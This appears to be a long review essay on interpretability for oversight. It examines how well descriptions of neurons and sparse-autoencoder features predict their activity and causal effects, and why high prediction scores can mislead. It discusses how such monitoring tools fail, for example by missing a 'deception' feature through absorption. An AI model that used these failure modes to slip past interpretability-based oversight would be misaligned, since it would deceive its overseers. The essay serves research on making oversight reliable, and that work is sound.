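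The experts' average rating correlated at 0.81 with the features' real activity. It was right for 27 of the 30 passages, compared with about 15 expected from guessing, and all three errors were misses. Because there were only 30 passages, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Averaging can cancel out individual experts' mistakes, so a doctor working alone would probably have done somewhat worse.

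The main limitation is that the researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores, in a dictionary of thousands. The experts therefore saw only features that a language model had already predicted well. The test also left out weak activity, because a passage counted as active only if the feature was among the 20 strongest on it.

Over a wider set of features, a small medical language model achieved an average correlation of about 0.44. This fell to between 0.23 and 0.33 when Bouchacourt and Brison reused the same descriptions on five other collections of medical text. The 0.81 and 0.44 figures cover different features, and only the first averages several people's answers, so the gap between them doesn't show how much better doctors are than the language model. To separate these effects, the researchers would need experts to judge features chosen at random.

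The automated results also show why leaving out weak activity matters. When a feature was among the five strongest on a passage, the language model gave it an average probability of 0.45 of being active. When it ranked between 16th and 20th, the average was only 0.21, although the feature was active in both cases. The model predicted better from written descriptions than from sets of example passages, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.31 respectively. The experiments with image classifiers relied on examples alone, so they don't show whether people would also predict better from descriptions.

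The other study, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), was smaller but asked participants both to describe features and to predict when they would be active. For each of two features in an image model, participants saw five bird photographs, each divided into 16 squares, with the feature's activity in each square marked as low, medium or high. They wrote what they thought the feature responded to, then rated every square of ten new photographs, five that activated the feature strongly and five random ones.

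One feature responded to tree branches and the other to water. People's predictions had average correlations of 0.51 and 0.63 with the real activity, though individuals varied widely. A language model scored 0.66 and 0.88 on the same features, even though it worked from written captions of the squares rather than the pictures. In 2023, people had done better than GPT-4 on GPT-2's neurons. Two features are too few to show that language models now have the advantage, but they are a reason not to treat a language model's simulation score as a low estimate of what people can do.

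These averages probably overstate how well people can predict when a feature will be active. Chiaburu and colleagues kept 16 of the 21 participants, excluding those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. This makes sense if the aim is to check an automated score against thoughtful answers, but a test of simulatability should also count overseers who cannot work out what a feature responds to. The researchers also chose the two features from among the most active in the dictionary, and both stood for everyday things that are easy to name.

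Most of the remaining participants correctly identified branches and water, but they found making predictions notably harder than writing descriptions. One participant could see what separated low activity from medium, but not medium from high. The features were completely inactive on six of the test photographs, and only seven of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

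## When is a high prediction score misleading?

A description can score highly and still be wrong if the test leaves out the inputs on which the description fails. It can also be right but uninformative, since even a network that has learned nothing contains predictable components. A language model acting as the simulator may also score well by using prior knowledge instead of the description. Better test inputs greatly reduce the first problem. The other two require comparisons with a baseline, which researchers do not yet make routinely.

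### Tests that leave out the hard cases

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports a stricter test of OpenAI's best descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. The researchers picked 300 neurons at random from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8 and tested each description in two ways. First, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. Second, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the description.

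On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the text that fit their descriptions (precision), and only 50% of the text that activated them fit their descriptions (recall). For example, a neuron with the description "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003. The descriptions still carried some information. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, and it fell to zero when the researchers randomly assigned each description to another neuron.

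Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score and the F1 score had a correlation of -0.1. All the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range, so the two measures may agree better across neurons in general. But an overseer would probably want to rely on the best-scoring descriptions, and among those the score did not help identify the accurate ones. The stricter test may also understate accuracy a little because it counts any activation above zero, so faint activity on unrelated text lowers recall as much as strong activity does.

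The researchers use an invented neuron to show how a wrong description can get a perfect score. The neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI computed its score from ten passages, five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. The first five all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. The mistake comes to light only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share q of all passages do, the chance of this is

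1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the wrong description gets a perfect score about 199 times out of 200. In the stricter test, half of the inputs that fit the description would contain "2001", so the description's precision would be 0.5.

EleutherAI's detection test understates false alarms, which are a problem even for a simulator that is nearly always right. Suppose a component is active on one token in 10,000, and the simulator flags 99% of the active tokens but also 1% of the inactive ones. The table compares the simulator's results on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens with its results on a million tokens of ordinary text.

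| | Balanced test | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Active tokens flagged | 990 of 1,000 | 99 of 100 |
| Inactive tokens flagged | 10 of 1,000 | 9,999 of 999,900 |
| Share of flagged tokens that are active | 99% | 1% |
| Correlation with real activity | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The simulator is right about 99% of the tokens in both cases. But someone who always predicted no activity would be right about 99.99% of tokens in ordinary text, so accuracy is a poor measure there. The correlation reveals the problem if researchers calculate it for ordinary text or weight the test results to match.

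For even half of the flagged tokens to be active, the simulator would have to flag at most about one inactive token in 10,000. A rate that low is hard to verify because it takes about 30,000 random inactive tokens per component, even if the simulator makes no false alarms. With no false alarms on n tokens, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/n. A language model could process that many tokens, but people could do so for only a few components.

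Testing near misses such as "2001" is more efficient because mistakes are likely there. This fixes much of the problem, although whoever writes the near misses has to guess how a description might fail. Searching for text that activates the component, as the researchers did, catches the opposite mistake without guessing.

Some descriptions are vague, and better test inputs do not fix that. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". One reader might take this to include pasta and another only pizza toppings, so their predictions would differ. The researchers left ambiguous sentences out of their test, so an overseer who faced them might do worse than the results suggest. They propose writing descriptions in a more exact form, perhaps a programming language. This would remove much of the ambiguity, but fewer people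 could read the descriptions.

### Features with hidden exceptions

Features from sparse autoencoders are usually easier to describe than neurons, but they can have exceptions that an ordinary test would almost never include. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for such exceptions in a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, they found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell that word.

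For "short", the information about the first letter was in another feature, which was active on variants of the word. When Chanin and colleagues switched that feature off, the model became much less likely to give the right letter. They then removed only the part of the feature's direction that represented "starts with S", and switching off the rest made little difference. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

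Absorption results from the penalty that keeps most features inactive. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the model's activity on the word "short" is their sum. An autoencoder can reproduce this sum exactly with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It can also do so with a single feature that points halfway between the two directions, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The second option has a lower penalty, so training favours it, and the "starts with S" feature stays inactive on "short".

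In a toy version with four artificial features, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features at a time, but no choice of size or sparsity eliminated it.

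Standard prediction tests hardly detect absorption. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, five times each. The absorption rate was 0.19 for a common design and 0.04 for a "Matryoshka" design, in which smaller dictionaries nest inside larger ones. But both designs scored 0.93 when a language model predicted the features' activity from their descriptions. The prediction score therefore gave no reason to prefer the Matryoshka design, even though it had far fewer hidden exceptions.

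A more careful test might lead someone to revise the description to "words that start with S, except 'short'". The score would improve, but an overseer relying on the feature to detect when the model uses the idea "starts with S" would still miss "short". The prediction score measures how well the description matches the feature, not whether the feature covers every case of the concept. Chanin and colleagues worry about this for features that people might use to detect bias or deception. An overseer could learn to predict a "deception" feature perfectly, including its exceptions, and still miss the deception in those cases.

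Researchers can measure absorption directly, but only for concepts they have already thought of and can label examples of. The measure used by Chanin and colleagues also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers, because by then the model has moved the information about the first letter to a later token. Changing how autoencoders learn seems more promising. The Matryoshka design has a low absorption rate but reproduces the model's activity slightly less accurately. Jin and colleagues reached a rate of 0.07 without this loss by penalising pairs of features that point in similar directions, but neither method removes absorption altogether.

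### Descriptions that fit only one kind of text

A description can also be right about one collection of text and wrong about another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this for neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a Wikipedia-based dataset, the most activating sentences began with dates and described events such as a battle or a record deal. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had seen only one of these collections would probably have been confident about what the neuron meant.

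The researchers looked for such patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of sets drawn at random. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction in BERT's activity. An easily seen pattern is therefore little reason to think that a neuron stands for a concept.

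Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT represents sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the model's activity, and sentences close together within a region tend to be alike. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they have something in common even if the direction means nothing. The annotators may also have seen patterns that were not there. One recorded nearly three times as many patterns per direction as another.

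Nobody in this study predicted activations from a description, but the description "questions about the meaning of songs" would probably score well on a test made of Quora questions and badly on one made of novels. When Bouchacourt and Brison reused medical descriptions on other collections, the descriptions also lost accuracy, though less sharply.

Testing on several collections is an easy and fairly effective remedy. In another experiment, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This pattern held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one collection, but for only about 2% in all four. So some associations hold widely, and more varied tests can identify them. A deployed model may still be given text unlike anything in the test collections, which is also when an overseer may most need the description to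 be right.

### Untrained networks earn high scores too

If a random direction can look as meaningful as a neuron, a random network might look as meaningful as a trained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced a model's learned weights with random numbers, which left it unable to predict text, and trained sparse autoencoders on its internal activity. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and was given EleutherAI's fuzzing test, which uses marked tokens.

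In the largest model, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word looked different every time it occurred. The features they found scored little better than chance, so the test does not give everything a high score.

A random network treats a given word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to single words. In the random versions of Pythia, for instance, it found features for "small" and "tasks". Given a short description, a person could accurately predict when these features respond, so they would deserve their high score. But the features don't come from training, so an overseer would learn nothing from them about what training had taught the model to do.

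A trained model also has many single-word features, which can raise its average score without showing that anyone understands its more complex parts. To separate the two kinds, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is each token's share of the feature's total activation. With logarithms to base 2, a feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and high prediction scores. In the random networks, features with higher entropy generally had lower scores.

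Reporting entropy alongside the score partly solves this problem, because a feature with a high score and high entropy is more likely to reflect something learned than one that responds to a single word. However, entropy doesn't measure how abstract a feature is. The meaningless features in the noise control also had high entropy, and a useful feature might respond to one important word.

Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by its prediction scores, and another group found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random networks among their smallest models, so size may explain part of the disagreement. They conclude only that a high average score is not enough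 to show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by leaving the language model intact and randomising parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one version and the encoder's weights at random values in another. In a third, they let each direction change during training but kept it close to its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

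None of the restricted versions was entirely random, because part of each could still learn. In the third version, a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which allows a good deal of learning. But a gap of 0.03 is much smaller than one would expect if prediction scores mainly measured how well an autoencoder had found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest using the restricted versions as a standard check and crediting a new method only for how far its score exceeds theirs. This would make scores easier to interpret, though a large gap would still not show that the features matter to the model's behaviour.

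Prediction scores also cover only the features that an autoencoder finds. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on 3,200 artificial features, some much rarer than others. Three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. An overseer looking for rare but dangerous behaviour might therefore have good descriptions of every feature the autoencoder found, but none of the relevant one.

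### When the simulator already knows the answer

Using a language model as the simulator creates a different difficulty, which researchers have studied mainly in tests of whole-model outputs. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had language models predict the answers of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. The simulator first reads about the task and may see which concepts matter most to the classifier. It then studies some examples with the classifier's answers, and finally predicts the classifier's answers on new texts that come without explanations.

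The team ran 24,560 combinations of classifiers, explanations and other settings for about $7, using GPT-4o-mini as the simulator. Different language models ranked the explanation methods similarly. The team presents the procedure as a cheap approximation that can help decide which human studies are worth running, rather than as a replacement for them.

However, consistent rankings do not show that the simulators were using the explanations. In 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated and extended the experiments with newer language models. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, simulators matched it more than 70% of the time when they were given only the task and the names of the possible answers. They must therefore have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps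 because those wrong answers were plausible.

Adding explanations changed few predictions. In one test, a simulator had to predict which biographies a classifier would label as dentist, physician or surgeon. One method linked the "dentist" label to words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another offered much less helpful evidence, listing words such as "Professor" and "Ph.D." as counting against the label. Yet both methods had the same average score, 0.712. Explanations raised scores slightly with three of the four simulators, and made the most difference when the answers were hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance".

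ConSim includes a version meant to prevent this shortcut by replacing the names of the answers with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only names the answer the classifier gave, and found that it let simulators take the shortcut anyway. A simulator learns from it that "Class_0" means "surgeon" and can go back to solving the task itself. This explanation outscored all the real methods, even though it reveals nothing about how the classifier works.

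They recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes in the test, using tasks that language models find difficult, and comparing every method with an explanation that only leaks the answer. These changes should make it harder to score well without using the explanations. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations, or might need them even less.

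Prior knowledge is less likely to inflate scores when simulators predict components. A language model may have learned about surgeons' work in training, but it has no prior information about when a particular feature in Gemma is active. In controls where researchers withheld the reference images or paired descriptions with the wrong neurons, predictions largely failed, as they should. Repeating such controls for each new test would be an easy way to show that the description contributes to the accuracy of the predictions.

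Some evidence also suggests that language models predict components much as people do. In a study by Jin and colleagues, three annotators wrote their own descriptions of 30 features and predicted each feature's activity on 15 passages, as GPT-5-mini had done. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average. Agreement was weaker on which features were easier to predict, with correlations between the annotators' scores and GPT-5-mini's ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 and averaging 0.74.

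This supports using language models in place of people for such tests, but the tests may be easy. In an example the researchers give, the feature responds to words for round shapes, and nine of the 15 passages have nothing to do with roundness. Picking out the passages that contain "round" or "circular" would probably produce nearly the right answers. On the harder task that Chiaburu and colleagues set, a language model predicted clearly better than people did. Agreement on easy passages therefore does not show that a language model can stand in for an overseer on difficult ones.

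## Does knowing when a component is active show what it does?

OpenAI's descriptions cover only the inputs that a neuron responds to, not its effects. They would not distinguish between two neurons that respond to full stops, one signalling that a capital letter comes next and the other counting sentences. If a developer switched off the first neuron, the model might stop capitalising sentences. Switching off the second might make it write four sentences when a user had asked for three.

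A component affects the output through its outgoing weights, the numbers by which later parts of the network multiply its activation. Two components could always have the same activation as each other, say 3 on some input, but have outgoing weights of +2 and −2 on the model's score for the word "yes". On that input, the first adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the score, making the model more likely to answer "yes", and the second adds 3 × (−2) = −6, making it less likely. Both components still get the same simulation score, because the formula contains only the predicted and real activations.

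The sign of a component's effect may matter more to an overseer than anything else about the component. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post on describing features by their effects, gives the example of a feature that is active on dangerous requests and makes the model more likely to refuse them. Another feature could be active on the same requests and make the model more likely to comply. A developer who confused the two and switched off the refusal feature would make the model more dangerous.

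Researchers can make this kind of mistake too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matches learned features to the true features of a toy model in a way that ignores sign, so a feature and its opposite match equally well. In one check, the learned feature pointed the wrong way, so turning it up pushed the output below zero. The toy model replaces negative numbers with zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero. Someone who did not know about the sign might have concluded that the feature did nothing.

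### Predicting what changes an activation

An input activates a component, and the component's activity then changes the output. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* reports a large human experiment on the first of these causal steps. Its premise is that someone who knows what causes a unit's activity should be able to predict how covering part of an image will change that activity. Examples alone can mislead people about the cause. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, so a set of dog photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to.

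For each question, the researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in an image classifier and made two copies. They covered one square in each copy, choosing the position that reduced the unit's activation most in one and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. The main experiment had 250 crowd workers in five groups, four of which also saw nine reference images for the unit.

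Participants were right about 67% to 68% of the time with synthetic reference images, which researchers had widely believed to isolate what causes a unit's activity. They did about as well, at 66% to 67%, with photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. With no reference images, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

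The reference images therefore prevented only 15% to 20% of the mistakes people would otherwise have made. Simple rules that ignore the unit, such as choosing the copy where the main object is still visible, were right 63% of the time. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result, because the two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers. The squares had a fixed size and could not always cover exactly what a unit responded to, so a more precise intervention might have been easier to predict.

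Borowski and colleagues used the same type of classifier but asked people to choose between two whole photographs, and people chose correctly 92% of the time. The tasks differ in several ways, but the gap suggests that people can recognise which images activate a unit without knowing which part of the image activates it.

Even a perfect score on the harder task would show only that people understand what makes a unit activate. A person could know that a unit responds to a dog's eyes but not to the rest of its face, without knowing whether the unit makes the classifier more or less likely to answer "dog".

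### Swapping activations between inputs

To test the second step, researchers have to change a component and see what happens to the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which found that OpenAI's best descriptions were often wrong about when neurons are active, also tests whether descriptions identify the neurons that matter to the output. It uses interchange interventions, which have three steps:

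1. Run the model on one input, the source, and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on another input, the base, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. Everything else runs as usual.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answer that belongs to the source.

For example, the base prompt might be "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes with 2024, and the source prompt "The year after 2000 is". If a neuron described as "years" carries the year that the model uses, swapping in its activation from the source prompt should change the answer to 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that affects this task.

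The researchers applied this test to descriptions that mention numbers, verbs, times or places, which together make up about 27% of OpenAI's descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they chose some groups of neurons at random, some by how confidently OpenAI's descriptions linked them to the concept, and some by how much more active they were on words for the concept than on other words in the test inputs.

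A developer who used the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would usually have done about as well by picking neurons at random. The only exception was neurons with descriptions about numbers, which did better than random ones but far worse than those picked by their measured activity.

The third method also relied on activity alone and did much better, so this result doesn't prove that activity reveals nothing about effects. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. This method had the advantage of using activity on the test inputs themselves, but its success suggests that the descriptions failed partly because they were inaccurate. Single neurons were also the wrong thing to look at, because swapping one neuron didn't change the model's answer in any task tested, and even the most effective groups contained hundreds.

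Knowing accurately when a component is active can help locate where a model represents a concept, but it does not by itself show what the model does with the concept there. The researchers point out that a neuron in the first layer may detect a number while one in a middle layer compares two numbers, yet the description "numerical values" could fit both.

### Input features and output features

Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features might reveal more about effects than descriptions of neurons do. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of description in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the component more on average. In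 the output test, the researchers increased the component's activation while the model containing it wrote text, then did the same with two random components. A language model had to identify from the description which text came from the described component. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The gap between the tests was widest for 2,560 neurons in a version of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. Another group had written several descriptions of each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. These descriptions passed the input test 90% of the time but the output test only 39% of the time, little better than chance. Choosing descriptions by simulation score had therefore produced good accounts of when the neurons were active but poor accounts of their effects.

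Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote descriptions from a component's effects. One method applies the model's last step directly to the component's direction to calculate which next tokens it favours. The other holds the component at a high value while the model reads some short passages, and records which tokens' scores change most. For one set of features in Gemma-2-2B, descriptions based on activating inputs passed the output test 49% of the time, and those based on effects passed 55% to 57% of the time. Descriptions that combined activating inputs with changes in token scores passed the output test 62% of the time and the input test 67%.

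Some features make sense only when we know both what activates them and what they promote. One is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Another is active on words such as "election" and "inauguration" and promotes words such as "day" and "year", as in "election year". For 100 features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on when the feature is active with descriptions based on its effects. The two were similar for 41% of features. For another 23%, the description based on effects was a more general version of the other. For the remaining 36%, the two described different aspects of the feature, and in about a third of these cases they had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so it may understate how often the two differ.

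These descriptions still don't solve the problem of the two weights, +6 and −6, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose, for simplicity, not to distinguish the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses. A description could therefore name the right topic without indicating whether the feature makes it more or less likely.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature an input score and an output score. Both use the 20 tokens that rank highest when the feature's direction is converted into token scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when the researchers turn the feature up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". The researchers call features with high input scores "input features" and those with high output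 scores "output features".

Few of the 6,800 features sampled from two Gemma-2 models had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Features in between scored low on both, perhaps because they mainly affect other components rather than the output directly.

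For example, one early feature is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect on the text, but turning it up a long way made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When Arad and colleagues turned it up, the model wrote about a girl with messy hair, although the tokens that most activate this feature are not words for hair. Knowing what activates these features would give a poor idea of what happens when someone turns them up.

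Steering means changing a component to influence what the model writes, and it works better when features are chosen by their effects. Arad and colleagues report scores two to three times as high as before on a standard benchmark, but the earlier scores were ones another group had published. When they ran the test both with and without selecting features by output score, selection improved the results by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in another. Asking the model for the desired content in the prompt still worked much better than steering with features.

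Arad and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Paulo and colleagues that descriptions which predict a feature's activity well tend, if anything, to be slightly worse at capturing its effects. The pattern across layers may explain this. If early features are easier to predict and later ones affect the output more directly, features with high simulation scores will tend to be those whose effects are hard to see. An auditor who examined only the most predictable components would then mainly see how the model processes its input, and learn less about what leads to its answers.

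### Inferring effects without intervening

An overseer who watches a model's outputs as well as its components may find that a feature tends to be active when the model gives a certain answer. This does not establish that the feature causes the answer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that this kind of evidence does not in general determine what an intervention will do.

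In one example, two components always have the same activation, but the output depends only on the second. The first component predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone has no effect on the output. Suppose a second model is the same except that its output depends only on the first component. The two models behave identically on every ordinary input, so an observer could not tell them apart from any record of activations and outputs. The observer would have to change one component without the other, or examine how the model is built.

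Guo and colleagues tested whether they could predict the effect of switching off features in four language models. They fitted a straight line to the relation between a feature's direction and the model's confidence in the right answer, and used the line to predict how that confidence would change. When switching a feature off had some effect, the line correctly predicted whether confidence would rise or fall only 17% to 35% of the time. The rate could be lower than guessing would give because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The line often predicted no change because it used only the last token of the prompt, whereas many features were active only on earlier tokens.

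In one example chosen for illustration, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that ranked first on a measure of association barely changed this probability, but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it.

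### Adding effects to the test

Effects can still be predictable. Guo and colleagues also predicted them from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. These predictions had the correct direction in 91% to 97% of the same cases. They were still good when the researchers steered a feature by as much as its highest observed activation, but at five times that amount, most were off by more than half. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) instead uses the model's weights to identify the tokens that a feature is linked to in the input and those it promotes in the output, and then checks such predictions by intervening.

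A defender of simulatability can therefore reply that the problem is what researchers have chosen to predict. Descriptions can also cover a component's effects, and people can be tested on predicting those. A component would then meet the criterion if a person could use its description to predict, on inputs they have not seen, when it will be active and how altering its activation would change the output.

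The new test would distinguish the two components with opposite weights. Switching off the first lowers the score for "yes" by 6, and switching off the second raises it by 6. Someone who knew only when the components were active would have to guess whether switching one off would raise or lower the score. The test should also measure errors in the predicted size of the effect, which a correlation ignores, because a developer needs to know whether an intervention will be too weak or too strong.

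This version of the criterion is much closer to what overseers need. It directly tests whether a person knows what a component's activity leads to, and partly tests whether they know where to intervene. But descriptions for it would be harder to write, because a feature's effects can depend on the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed features from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each and compared the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. Among the features they selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in, 10,632 had enough data, and only 25 of those changed the scores in one consistent direction. Only three of the 239 features they selected from tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt did so.

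These features still affected the model's performance. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of them together in a task of matching words to labels, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 18%. Removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average.

A short list of promoted words would describe most of these features poorly, but the results don't rule out other descriptions. A feature that helps with copying should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, and someone who knew its role could predict both. Hoang and colleagues measured whether a feature's effects point the same way but didn't test whether people can predict them. More than half of the features in each group fitted none of their categories, so it is unclear how many have effects that a person could describe briefly. They also studied only one layer of a small model.

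Testing features one at a time can also miss how they act together. Suppose either of two features is enough to make a model refuse a request. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so a person could predict both results correctly and still be surprised when the model complies with both switched off. Arad and colleagues steered with one feature at a time and left open how features combine or interfere. Testing every pair among 65,000 features would take about two billion interventions for each prompt, so an auditor would have to choose which combinations to examine.

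Adding effects to the test also makes the weak and sufficient forms of the criterion more plausible, because someone who passes is more likely to have the understanding that oversight needs. It makes the necessary form less plausible, because an overseer who already manages without predicting when components are active would now have to predict their effects as well.

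## How do people predict complex systems, and must they understand them to do so?

People can often predict a system without knowing how it works. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides by the pull of the moon and the sun, and most sailors still need only a table. The tables work because the tides follow a regular pattern. If engineers built a barrier across an estuary, the local table would become inaccurate, and a sailor who knew only the table could not work out the new times.

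The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation should let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, especially if someone had intervened to change a cause. People can predict from a regular pattern without being able to answer such questions. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of a barometer, whose reading helps predict the weather but doesn't cause it. Someone who had only compared readings with the weather could use the barometer to forecast rain, but might wrongly think that moving the needle from "rain" to "fair" would prevent it.

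On Woodward's account, understanding a system includes being able to predict correctly how it will behave when someone changes it. This is another reason to test whether people can predict a component's effects, and not only its activity.

Two systems can also reach the same answers by different methods. Zhao and colleagues quote the philosopher Carl Craver on the slide rule, which multiplies by sliding one stick along another to add lengths marked on logarithmic scales. Because log 2 + log 3 = log 6, the combined length gives the product of 2 and 3. A slide rule produces the same products as a person doing arithmetic, but, as Craver puts it, "that is not how most humans multiply". It would be a poor guide to people's mistakes. A child who forgets to carry a digit will get 17 × 6 wrong, for example, and nothing in a slide rule corresponds to carrying. A description of a component could have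 the same weakness if it picks out the right inputs by a rule that the network doesn't use. An overseer who relied on it would do well until the network made a mistake that the rule doesn't predict.

### Running a factory without being able to explain it

Psychologists have studied how far people can get without understanding by giving them small artificial systems to run. In the best-known experiments, by Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, volunteers managed a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory produced, and tried to bring production to a target and keep it there. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation behind the factory:

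new output = 2 × workers − previous output

Here output is in thousands of tons and workers in hundreds. The simulation keeps output between 1 and 12, and on about two-thirds of turns it randomly raises or lowers output by 1.

The equation is short but hard to discover. Suppose the target is 9,000 tons and the factory has just produced 6,000. Ignoring the random changes, a manager who employs 900 workers will get 12,000 tons, and keeping the workforce at 900 will make output alternate between 6,000 and 12,000. The manager can hit the target by averaging the previous output and the target, then employing one worker for every 10 tons of that average. After an output of 5,000 tons, for example, the average is 7,000, so 700 workers will produce 9,000 tons.

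Practice made volunteers significantly better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about it. The questions required forward simulation, such as predicting the factory's next output if it has just produced 6,000 tons and the manager now employs 900 workers. When the researchers asked people how they had controlled the system, many said they were "unable to put it into words", according to *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997), a review of research on learning that people find hard to describe. Volunteers who were taught how the system worked answered the questions better, but they controlled the factory better only if they also had to talk through what they were doing as they worked.

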